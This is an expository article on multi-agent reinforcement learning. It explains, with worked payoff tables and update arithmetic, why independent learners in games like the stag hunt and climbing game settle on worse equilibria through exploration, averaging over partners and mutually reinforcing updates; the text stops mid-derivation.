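# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning converges to Pareto-dominated equilibria: exploration and uncertainty about other agents

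## Games with a better equilibrium and a safer one

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward while the others do the same. The reward for an action therefore depends on what the other agents are doing, which keeps changing. Many of these problems have more than one stable outcome, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Sometimes one stable outcome gives every agent more reward than another. Learning algorithms often end up in the worse one, even in games where all the agents have the same goal.

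Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, observed this in small games with two agents and three actions each. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same tendency in algorithms that were widely used at the time. Game theorists call the question of which stable outcome the players reach "equilibrium selection", and it is separate from whether learning settles down. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, point out that proving learning converges once it is near a stable equilibrium does not show which equilibrium it gets near.

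### What the agents are and how they learn

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a recent survey, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent is a learner that takes actions, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A joint policy is one policy for every agent. An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Much of the work on equilibrium selection uses single-step games, in which the agents choose at the same moment, each receives a payoff, and they play again. In these games, the return is the payoff of one round. "Partner" will mean any other agent learning in the same game, whether or not it is cooperative.

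A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the expected return of each action a. After trying an action, it moves that estimate part of the way toward the reward r it received: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is the learning rate. It then favours the actions with the highest estimates. A policy-gradient learner instead adjusts the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises expected return. Actions with a higher expected return than the policy's current average tend to gain probability, and the rest tend to lose it.

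Value-based and policy-gradient learners both have to try actions that do not yet look best. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a value-based learner picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its best-rated one. Practitioners often start with a high ε and lower it during training. Policy-gradient learners more often use an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that grows as the policy spreads probability more evenly over the actions. A higher weight on that term, called the temperature, keeps the policy more random.

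The simplest way to train several agents is to give each its own copy of a single-agent algorithm. Claus and Boutilier call these agents independent learners. Each learns from its own actions and rewards and treats its partners as part of the environment.

### Equilibria, and what makes one worse than another

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates this in reinforcement learning terms as the condition that one more step of policy improvement on any single agent, with the other agents' policies fixed, changes nothing. A group of learners can converge to any of several equilibria with quite different returns, and an agent that considers only its own alternatives has no reason to leave any of them. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium therefore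 does not establish how well an algorithm performs.

One joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives no agent a lower return and gives at least one agent a higher return. A Pareto-dominated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that another joint policy dominates, whether or not that other policy is itself an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, two defectors earn 1 each and two cooperators earn 3 each, but a lone defector earns 5, so mutual cooperation is not stable and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Learners that end up defecting in this game therefore had no better equilibrium to reach.

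Failure to reach the better outcome is most puzzling when that outcome is also stable. Christianos and colleagues isolate such cases by defining no-conflict games, in which the same joint policies are best for every agent. Formally, if G_i(π) is agent i's return under joint policy π, the set of policies that maximise G_i(π) is the same for all i. Every policy in this set is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain by deviating from a policy that already gives it the highest return the game allows. A common-reward game is the special case in which all agents always receive the same reward. Opposed interests cannot explain why learners miss the best outcome of a no-conflict game.

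An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a payoff at least as high as in any other equilibrium. Every no-conflict game has at least one such equilibrium and may have several with the same payoffs.

### Three small games

The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In the version that Christianos and colleagues use, action A is hunting the stag and action B is hunting the hare. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

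| Stag hunt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two pure equilibria, meaning that no agent randomises. At (A, A), an agent that switches to B lowers its reward from 4 to 3. At (B, B), an agent that switches to A lowers its reward from 2 to 0. Both agents get twice as much at (A, A) as at (B, B), so (B, B) is Pareto-dominated. This is a no-conflict game because both agents prefer (A, A) to every other outcome, but it is not a common-reward game because the agents get different rewards when they choose different actions.

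If the partner plays A with probability p, then A earns 4p on average and B earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. So A, the stag, is better only when p is greater than 2/3. At exactly 2/3 an agent is indifferent between the two actions, and if both agents play A with that probability, they are at a third, mixed equilibrium.

The other two games come from Claus and Boutilier and have three actions per agent and a common reward, so one number per cell is enough. The climbing game looks like this:

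| Climbing game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game's pure equilibria are (A, A), worth 11, and (B, B), worth 7. The outcome (C, C) is not an equilibrium, because the column agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by moving to B. The row agent can then raise it to 7 by also moving to B. After that, the agents cannot improve by moving one at a time. Reaching 11 requires both to switch to A together, and if only one switches, the reward falls by 37.

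| Penalty game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 10 | 0 | −100 |

The penalty game has three pure equilibria. Two of them, (A, C) and (C, A), are worth 10, and (B, B) is worth 2. Unlike in the climbing game, the agents must also agree on which of the two good equilibria to play. If one aims for (A, C) and the other for (C, A), they receive −100. Claus and Boutilier varied this penalty between 0 and −100; the table uses Christianos and colleagues' value of −100.

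These games are tiny and old, but researchers still use them to test coordination. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses both the climbing game and the penalty game. They are useful because anyone can work out the right answer by eye, so a failure to reach it has to come from the way the agents learn.

In each of the three games, one action is "safer" in the loose sense that its lowest possible payoff is higher than that of any other action. In the stag hunt, the lowest payoff is 2 for B and 0 for A. In the climbing game, it is 0 for C and −30 for both A and B. In the penalty game, it is 0 for B and −100 for both A and C. Game theory also has a stricter definition of "safer".

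### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* as a way to compare equilibria when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is how much they would lose by switching actions while the other player does not. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' deviation losses is larger.

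In the stag hunt, an agent that leaves (A, A) loses 4 − 3 = 1, and the product of the two agents' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that leaves (B, B) loses 2 − 0 = 2, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4. (B, B) has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant, although (A, A) is payoff-dominant. This result does not depend on these exact payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses a stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter earns 1 and a hare hunter always earns 3, and the products are again 1 and 4.

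For symmetric games with two actions there is a second way to run the test, and it is the one that connects risk dominance to learning. Let a be the payoff to each agent when both play the first action and d the payoff when both play the second. Let b be the payoff to an agent that plays the first action while its partner plays the second, and c the payoff to an agent that does the reverse. Both coordinated outcomes are strict equilibria when a > c and d > b. By symmetry the two agents' losses are equal, so the products are squares, and the first equilibrium is risk-dominant when

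(a − c)² > (d − b)².

Both brackets are positive, so the squares can go, which leaves a − c > d − b. This is the form in which *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) defines risk dominance for symmetric games. Moving terms across and halving gives

(a + b)/2 > (c + d)/2.

The left side is the first action's average payoff against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the right side is the second action's average payoff against the same partner. The risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric two-action game is therefore the one whose action is best against a partner choosing at random, as *Playing it Safe* (2023) also states. In the stag hunt, A averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and B averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so the equilibrium in which both play B is risk-dominant. The tipping point leads to the same conclusion, because A is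 the better choice only if the partner plays A more than two-thirds of the time, and a coin-tosser plays it half the time.

This equivalence need not hold in larger games, where the action that does best against a random partner may not belong to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The penalty game is an example. With more than two actions, one common extension of risk dominance, which *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) uses for symmetric coordination games, compares equilibria two at a time. In the same comparison between (A, C) and (B, B), each agent would lose 10 by switching alone from (A, C) to B, so the product of losses is 100. Each would lose 2 by switching alone from (B, B) to its action in (A, C), so the product is 4. (A, C) therefore risk-dominates (B, B), and by symmetry so does (C, A). However, against a partner who picks each action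 with probability one third, A and C each average −30 and B averages 0.67. The two tests disagree because the rewards of −100 occur only when the agents aim at different good equilibria, and a comparison of (A, C) with (B, B) leaves those outcomes out.

The equivalence also fails in the climbing game, but in a different way. The best action against a random partner is C, which averages 3.67 for the row agent, while A and B each average below −6. But C belongs to no pure equilibrium, so a method that only ranks the pure equilibria cannot select it.

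With more than two agents, criteria for the safer equilibrium can disagree, even when each agent has only two actions. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, describe a three-player game. The first action gives a player 4 if both partners also choose it and 0 otherwise. The second gives 3 if both partners choose it, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The first action is risk-dominant under Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure, which Youngse Kim worked out for such games in 1996. But against two partners who each choose by tossing a coin, the first action averages 4/4 = 1 and the second averages (3 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, computed and compared the equilibria that several competing theories select in stag hunts with any number of players.

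The random-partner test helps explain why learners end up where they do more directly than comparing products of deviation losses does. According to the usual explanation, a learner faces erratic partners early in training, as in the test, but the learner never multiplies anyone's deviation losses.

### The usual explanation, in five premises

Christianos and colleagues trace the problem to exploration. Policies are nearly uniform when training starts, so in the stag hunt A earns agent 1 about 2 on average and B about 2.5, and agent 1 shifts toward B. That makes A less attractive to agent 2, which also shifts toward B, and each shift reinforces the other until both agents settle on (B, B). Claus and Boutilier had already pointed out in 1998 that learners whose exploration decays have only a small and shrinking chance of leaving an established equilibrium. The combined explanation rests on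 five premises.

1. Against a partner that acts at random, the safer action earns more on average than the action the better equilibrium requires.
2. Learners score each of their own actions by its average return over whatever their partners currently do. (The resulting preference for actions that do tolerably with many partner actions has a name, relative overgeneralization.)
3. Early in training, the partners' behaviour really is close to random.
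4. Because all agents update at the same time, each agent's early shift toward the safer action makes that action more attractive to its partners, and so the first preference reinforces itself.
5. Exploration fades before anything happens that could reverse the preference.

Premise 1 is a matter of arithmetic and holds only in some games. Premises 2 to 5 are claims about learning algorithms, and a designer can make most of them false, for instance by scoring each action by its best case over partners, as Christianos and colleagues do. Each premise therefore needs its own test, ideally one that leaves the other four unchanged.

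## How a learner scores its own actions while its partners explore

An independent learner keeps one number for each of its own actions, although its reward also depends on what its partners do. In ordinary Q-learning, that number tracks an average over the partners' behaviour. Suppose the partners currently play the combination of actions b with probability π₋ᵢ(b). Agent i's averaged action value for its own action a is then

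Q̄ᵢ(a) = Σ_b π₋ᵢ(b) · Rᵢ(a, b),

where Rᵢ(a, b) is agent i's expected reward when it plays a and its partners play b. In a single-step game, Rᵢ(a, b) is also the joint-action value of the combination (a, b). The game fixes the joint-action values once and for all, but Q̄ᵢ(a) moves whenever a partner changes its policy.

A learner that cannot observe its partners' actions cannot fill in a table of joint-action values, so it stores values only for its own actions, which also saves memory. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey with experiments, count the entries for seven agents with six actions each. For each state, the independent learners need 42 values in total, while a single joint table needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

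### From single rewards to an average

While the partners' policies stay fixed, the expected reward after action a is Q̄(a), so each Q-learning update for a closes, on average, a fraction α of the gap between the learner's estimate and Q̄(a). After k tries, the expected gap is (1 − α)ᵏ times its original size. With α = 0.1, about 22 tries remove 90% of it. The estimate still fluctuates after that because individual rewards vary. A stag hunter whose partner chooses by coin toss receives either 4 or 0, and at α = 0.1 its estimate for the stag fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.46.

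Partners that are also learning change their behaviour, so the argument holds only if they change little while the learner tries each action a couple of dozen times. This is a strong assumption because a learner rarely tries the actions it rates poorly. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it tries a poorly rated action once every 30 rounds on average, so 22 tries take about 660 rounds. Until then, the action's score in the table is out of date.

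Some algorithms make agents change their policies slowly. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents one in which agents evaluate their current policies on a fast timescale, using a variant of Q-learning, and explore new policies on a slower one. These independent learners provably converge to team-optimal policies in common-interest games. Independent learners can therefore reach the best outcome if they keep exploring whole policies and not just single actions.

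### The climbing game, one reply at a time

Against a partner that picks every action equally often, the averaged action values are these:

| Agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, either agent | 2 | 2.5 | – |
| Climbing game, row agent | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Climbing game, column agent | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

The two agents in the climbing game score their actions differently because the game is not symmetric. The reward is 6 for (C, B) and 0 for (B, C). Both agents still score C highest by a wide margin, so their first joint choice is (C, C), which gives a reward of 5.

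From there, the best replies traced earlier lead through (C, B) to (B, B), but exploration delays both steps. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with three actions, an agent plays its top-rated action with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. If the row agent's top-rated action is C, the column agent's average payoffs are 6 − 35ε/3 for B and 5 − 10ε/3 for C. B has the higher average only when ε is below 0.12. Above that, the occasional −30 when the row agent explores A outweighs the extra point B earns against C, and the agents stay at (C, C) even though it is not an equilibrium. The row agent's move from C to B requires an even lower ε, about 0.08.

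The climb ends at (B, B). The row agent would prefer A there only if the column agent played A more than 77% of the time and B otherwise. When the column agent plays A between about 3% and 77% of the time, the row agent's best action is C, because C avoids the −30 whichever of the two its partner picks. A partner that shifts gradually toward the best equilibrium therefore drives the row agent to C first.

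### How much exploration is too much

Suppose the column agent has somehow settled on A already and departs from it only to explore. The row agent's averages are then

Q̄(A) = 11(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) = 11 − 52ε/3

Q̄(C) = 6(ε/3) + 5(ε/3) = 11ε/3.

A scores highest only while ε is below 11/21, or about 0.52. Above that, the row agent prefers C even though its partner's top-rated action is the right one. With the roles reversed, the column agent's threshold is about 0.58. In the stag hunt, the threshold is 0.67. It is much lower in the penalty game because a mismatch there carries a penalty of 100. If the partner has settled on one of the good equilibria, the matching action scores higher than B only while ε is below about 0.25.

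A schedule that lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 ends below all of these thresholds, so with two agents, exploration late in training does little harm to a good equilibrium that the agents have already found. Exploration does its damage earlier in training. In the climbing game, both agents have usually rated C highest for a long time by the time ε falls below 0.52, so the threshold no longer applies, because it assumes that the partner already favors A.

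*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. They receive 3 if both play A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does, so playing A is better when the partner plays it more than 2/5 of the time. Early in training, a partner acting at random plays A only 1/3 of the time, so avoiding A scores slightly better. Once the partner rates A highest, playing A is better for any exploration rate ε below 0.9.

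Having more partners makes late exploration a problem too. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of an agent's partners explores in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten agents at ε = 0.1, at least one of a learner's nine partners explores in 61% of rounds. Exploring agents sometimes draw their top-rated action anyway, so with three actions each, at least one partner plays something other than its top-rated action in about 46% of rounds. To reduce the 61% to 10%, each agent would have to explore only about 1.2% of the time.

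Partners' exploration can be enough to undo a good equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt pays 3 for a hare, 4 for a successful stag hunt and 1 for a failed one. With two agents at ε = 0.1 that both rate the stag highest, each hunts the stag with probability 0.95, so hunting the stag pays 3.85 on average. If the hunt instead needs ten agents, all nine partners hunt the stag with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the average payoff falls to 2.89. Each agent then does better with a hare, even though all its partners rate the stag highest.

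### Partners' exploration as noise

Matignon and colleagues treat partners' exploration as one of the main obstacles to independent learning. They define "global exploration" as the probability that at least one agent explores. This includes the learner itself, so the exponent in the formula is n instead of n − 1. When a familiar action gives an unexpectedly low reward, a learner cannot tell whether a partner has changed its policy or is only exploring, or whether the game itself is random. If it treats every exploratory action as a lasting change, it can abandon a good policy, and its partners may then react to that. A low learning rate reduces the effect of each unexpected reward. A rate of 1 works in a deterministic problem with one agent, but not here, even if the game is deterministic. For a global exploration of 0.1, they recommend a learning rate of about 0.1.

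They also describe which equilibria are vulnerable. In a common-reward game, a joint policy "shadows" an equilibrium if some single-agent deviation from the equilibrium gives a lower reward than the worst single-agent deviation from that joint policy. In the climbing game, the reward can drop to −30 when one agent deviates from (A, A), but it never falls below 0 when one agent deviates from (C, C). So (C, C) shadows both (A, A) and (B, B).

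Shadowing compares worst cases, though, while a Q-learner compares averages, so the two can disagree. If the penalty game's −100 becomes −5, (B, B) still shadows both good equilibria, but against a random partner A averages 1.67 and B only 0.67. The definition of shadowing also does not carry over to the stag hunt, where an agent that deserts the hunt still earns 3 and the partner left behind gets nothing. The stag is unattractive to a learner there because its partner may deviate. A learner's own deviation and its partner's reduce its reward equally only when the reward is common.

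The experiments in the survey mostly support the view that averaging is to blame, but the best-known figures need careful interpretation. Plain Q-learning reached (A, A) in 16% of 500 trials of the climbing game, with an exploration schedule tuned by hand for the best result. In the penalty game with a penalty of −100, it reached a good equilibrium in 97% of trials. Both sets of runs used a learning rate of 0.9, which makes an estimate little more than the latest reward. One success can raise the estimate for A from −100 to −1. Because these learners hardly average over their partners' actions, the 97% is weak evidence against the averaging view, even though B is by far the best action against a random partner. Success in the penalty game also depended heavily on the exploration schedule. In a separate comparison on that game, the fastest decay of exploration gave 0% and the slowest 73%.

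Matignon and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a game with six states, using a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant ε of 0.05. The first agent can take a safe route with a reward of 7 or a route that leads to a higher reward if both agents then choose matching actions. When there was no penalty for a mismatch, plain Q-learning found the better route in all 200 trials. When the penalty was 100, it found the better route in 6% of trials and took the safe route in the rest. A variant that ignores bad outcomes when it updates its scores found the better route in every trial of both versions.

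### Relative overgeneralization

The name for this preference comes from evolutionary computation. A cooperative coevolutionary algorithm splits a problem into parts and breeds a separate population of candidates for each part. A candidate can't be scored alone, so the algorithm combines it with candidates from the other populations and scores the whole. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Wiegand (2003) studied the version in which each candidate is paired with every member of the other population and receives the average score. This score corresponds to the averaged action value, with the make-up of the other population in place of the partner's policy.

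Wiegand found that such populations tend to move toward regions where many candidates do well with one another, even if the best combination lies elsewhere, and called this relative overgeneralization. The dissertation gives payoff tables for a test problem with two peaks, worth 100 and 75, on a grid of eight values per population. When the higher peak is broad, the value that leads to it averages 68 over all eight partners, and the value that leads to the lower peak averages 57.5. When the higher peak is narrow, the average for its value falls to 29.6, while the average for the lower peak's value stays the same.

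The model behind the analysis has infinite populations, perfect information and no random noise, so bad luck and sampling error can't explain the failure. Wiegand also proved that a unique highest payoff is always a stable resting point, so populations that start close enough to it will stay. But its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, can be small. The later paper *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the winners as jacks-of-all-trades, which do reasonably well with the average collaborator.

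The diagnosis suggested scoring candidates partly by how well they do with their ideal collaborators. Panait, Wiegand and Luke found in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization* that the right amount of this bias varied a good deal from problem to problem. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) showed that these algorithms converge to the global optimum if set up properly and given enough resources. The failure therefore comes from particular ways of scoring and sampling partners, not from coevolution itself.

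Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In their definition, relative overgeneralization occurs when agents prefer a worse Nash equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better when matched with arbitrary partner actions. Their example has a common reward:

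| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, a earns 3.33 on average, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so a learner that scores actions by their average reward favours (c, c), worth 7, over (a, a), worth 10. This happens even though no outcome is punished, because b and c earn moderate rewards with each other, while a earns a reward only when both agents choose it.

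Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. In a two-agent game with a common reward and only two actions, where (A, A) is the better equilibrium, the row agent prefers B against a random partner if R(B, A) + R(B, B) > R(A, A) + R(A, B). The column agent prefers B if R(A, B) + R(B, B) > R(A, A) + R(B, A). If both were true, adding them would give R(B, B) > R(A, A), which contradicts (A, A) being the better equilibrium. So at most one agent can prefer B.

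The limit no longer applies when the agents' rewards differ, as in the stag hunt, or when a third agent joins. Suppose three agents each choose A or B and share a reward of 11 if all play A, −30 if exactly two do, 0 if one does and 5 if none does. Against partners that play each action half the time, A averages −12.25 and B averages −6.25, even though everyone playing A is the best equilibrium.

### What relative overgeneralization is not

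Several other problems look much the same from outside, because in each of them the agents end up with low rewards and misleading scores.

A partner's exploration makes a learner's rewards vary, much as random rewards do. In a variant of their six-state game, Matignon and colleagues replace the safe route's reward of 7 with an equal chance of 14 or 0. A learner is right to average over this randomness because no choice of action changes the odds. Averaging over a partner's actions is different because the partner will change its behaviour. An independent learner receives both kinds of variation in the same stream of rewards, so scoring each action by its best outcome is risky. Doing so keeps the learner from undervaluing an action because of a partner's mistakes, but it also makes the learner overrate actions that occasionally yield a high reward by chance. Lenient and hysteretic learners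 attempt a compromise between averaging and using the best outcome.

Non-stationarity means that an agent's estimates go out of date as its partners learn. It can make relative overgeneralization worse, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but either can occur without the other. In the climbing game, A's average payoff is −6.33 against a partner that always plays at random. A row agent that knew this average exactly would still choose C, which is the correct choice against that partner.

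Agents can converge to a worse equilibrium even after finding the best outcome. In 900 rounds of uniformly random play in the climbing game, they play (A, A) and receive 11 about 100 times. But each agent also gets −30 about as often when it plays A, which pulls down its average for A. Once the agents are at (B, B) with ε = 0.1, they still play (A, A) about once in 900 rounds. With α = 0.1, that one reward raises an agent's estimate for A from about −27.6 to −23.8, and the next few tries of A lower it again. In a large problem, the agents may never try the right combination, and then a better way of scoring actions won't help because they have no rewards from that combination to score.

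Large action sets can cause both problems at once. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) uses a task in which two predators must grab a prey in the same step. In its first experiment, a joint catch gives a reward of 10 and a lone attempt gives a penalty of 2. If the task is reduced to a single step with both predators next to the prey, attempting a catch has the higher expected reward only when the partner attempts one more than one time in seven. A partner choosing uniformly among eight or more actions does so less often than that. Successful catches are then also rare, so the learner has few good experiences to average.

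### Policy gradients and continuous actions

Policy-gradient learners need not keep a table of action values, but the same average enters their updates. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, derive the gradient for agents that share a reward and choose from a continuous range of actions. At each state, agent i's gradient weights its action aᵢ by

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = ∫ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) da₋ᵢ,

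which is the joint-action value averaged over the partners' policies. If a broad, lower peak has the better average, the gradient pulls the policy toward it. Experiments by Shi and colleagues bear this out: value-based and policy-gradient algorithms both failed on tasks of this kind. How one agent's updates then change the next agent's gradient is a separate question.

A learner with more information may still average over its partners' actions. Wei and colleagues examine MADDPG, a widely used algorithm whose value estimate takes every agent's action as input during training. To update one agent's policy, MADDPG evaluates that agent's action alongside partner actions from a store of past experience. Because these are the partners' old, partly exploratory actions rather than their best replies, the update still averages over them.

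Their alternative learns a distribution over joint actions, from which each agent carries out its own part. The temperature starts high to spread the search over the whole joint-action space, and later drops quickly so that the agents settle on one peak. They tested it on a continuous version of the two-peak problem, where the gradient points to the lower peak almost everywhere. Over 50 runs, the new method reached the higher peak 72% of the time and MADDPG never did. The new method both represents joint actions and searches more widely, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The joint-action distribution also becomes unwieldy as the number of agents grows.

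### Errors in training and errors in execution

In *Negotiated Reasoning*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) classify relative overgeneralization by when it causes harm. They consider agents that model their partners during training but act separately afterwards.

Perceived relative overgeneralization happens during training, when each agent fits a joint policy made up of its own policy and its model of its partners. It occurs if at least one agent could get closer to the optimal joint policy by replacing that model with the partners' optimal behaviour. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Typically, an agent models its partner from a record of random play and chooses the safe action as a result. This is the averaging problem from the climbing game.

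Executed relative overgeneralization happens when the agents act. It is present if telling some agent what the others are about to do would raise the team's return. In Sheng and colleagues' example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the best joint actions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both agents have correctly learned to play 0 and 1 with equal probability. Because they act separately, they end up at (0, 0) or (1, 1) half the time.

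The second definition uses the term too broadly. Its example has no safe action, and no agent has undervalued an action. Other researchers call this problem miscoordination, and agreeing on a tie-breaking rule is enough to fix it. Such a rule would not help the row agent in the climbing game, because that agent clearly prefers the wrong action.

Their experiments show the original problem more plainly. Three agents face a reward with two peaks, a broad one worth 0 and a better one worth 10, and the width of the better peak varies. The soft Q-learning method of Wei and colleagues averaged 8.92 when the better peak was widest, but −0.58 and −0.34 at the two narrower widths, where it had gone to the wrong peak. A method in which the agents settle their choices through rounds of negotiation stayed above 9.5 at every width. The better peak was always worth 10, so the soft Q-learner failed at the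 narrower widths because too few partner actions led to it.

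## How simultaneous updates turn an early preference into a settled outcome

At the start of training, a learner favours the action that earns more on average with a random partner. But partners do not stay random, and if they came to hunt the stag often enough, the averages would change and the early preference would disappear. The fourth premise, that the agents' early shifts reinforce each other, is meant to explain why this rarely happens.

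### The feedback loop in numbers

In the stag hunt, let p be the probability that an agent plays A (the stag) and q the probability that its partner does. A earns 4q on average and B earns 2 + q, so the agent's expected return is

J = p · 4q + (1 − p)(2 + q) = 2 + q + p(3q − 2).

Suppose the agent adjusts p directly. The policy gradient is then the derivative of J with respect to p, which is 3q − 2. This is the advantage of A over B, and it is positive only when q exceeds 2/3. With learning rate η, each update is

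p ← p + η(3q − 2),

and the agent stops at 0 or 1 if a step would take it further. The partner applies the same rule with p and q exchanged. If both start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, exact gradients produce this sequence:

| Updates made | Each agent's probability of A | Advantage of A | Each agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.450 | −0.65 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.385 | −0.85 | 2.06 |
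| 3 | 0.301 | −1.10 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.191 | −1.43 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.048 | −1.86 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

The distance between each agent's probability of hunting stag and the tipping point of 2/3 grows by 30% with every update until the probability reaches 0 or 1. If the partner's probability had stayed at 0.5, the advantage of hunting stag would have stayed at −0.5, and the agent would have needed ten updates instead of six to stop hunting stag.

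Each agent follows its own gradient uphill, but that gradient covers only the effect of the agent's own change. In the first update, an agent gains 0.025 by hunting the stag less often but loses about 0.12 because its partner does the same. Both agents end up with less than the 2.25 they had when they acted at random.

The loop itself does not favour the hare. If both agents start at 0.75, the same rule takes them to 1 in six updates, because each agent's move toward the stag makes the stag more attractive to the other. Agents that start by choosing at random settle on the hare only because a partner choosing at random is below the tipping point.

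A value-based learner with epsilon-greedy exploration goes through the same loop in jumps. With ε = 0.1, once the partner rates the hare above the stag, it hunts the stag only 5% of the time, and the stag's disadvantage grows from 0.5 to 1.85.

The fourth premise specifies simultaneous updates, but the loop requires only that both agents keep learning. If they start at 0.5 and take turns updating, with η still at 0.1, they are at 0.38 and 0.35 after two updates each, slightly lower than when they update together. Timing matters, however, when they start on opposite sides of the tipping point. Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.9 and agent 2 at 0.4. If agent 2 learns first while agent 1 waits, agent 2 rises to 1 and both end up hunting the stag. If agent 1 learns first, it drops to 0 and both end up hunting hares.

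### Which starting points lead to the stag

With small steps, it is possible to work out where every pair of starting policies leads. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two agents' probabilities of A, and measure each from the tipping point: u = p₁ − 2/3 and v = p₂ − 2/3. In continuous time the updates become

du/dt = 3v and dv/dt = 3u.

Adding the two equations shows that u + v grows exponentially, and subtracting them shows that u − v shrinks exponentially. The agents therefore become more alike as their joint distance from the tipping point increases. The outcome depends only on the initial sign of u + v. Both agents settle on stag if p₁ + p₂ starts above 4/3, and on hare if it starts below 4/3. Stopping at 0 or 1 does not change this, because an agent reaches either limit only after both are on the same side of the tipping point.

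The starting points form a square with sides of length 1. The part where p₁ + p₂ exceeds 4/3 is a triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium has area

½ · (2/3)² = 2/9,

or about 22% of the square.

This calculation assumes both agents have the same learning rate. If agent 1 learns faster, the dividing line tilts, and agent 2's starting policy counts for more. The basin of the better equilibrium grows to 25% if one agent learns four times as fast as the other. It approaches one third as the difference in speed increases, because the fast learner adapts to the slow one's starting policy. Unequal learning rates therefore help a little, but they never make the stag the more likely outcome.

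### Why the parameterisation matters

Neural-network policies do not usually adjust a probability directly. They adjust a score for each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference θ between the two scores matters, and

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The effect is therefore largest for an agent that plays both actions equally often and almost zero for one that nearly always plays the same action.

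If θ moves at a speed equal to the advantage, the probabilities follow

dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)(3p₂ − 2),

with the corresponding equation for agent 2. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In reinforcement learning it describes the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes and not by how much the parameters do.

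Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, worked out the basins exactly. Their stag hunt has slightly different payoffs but the same advantage, 3q − 2, so their answer applies here too. They first find a quantity that does not change as the agents learn. Dividing one agent's equation by the other's and separating the variables gives

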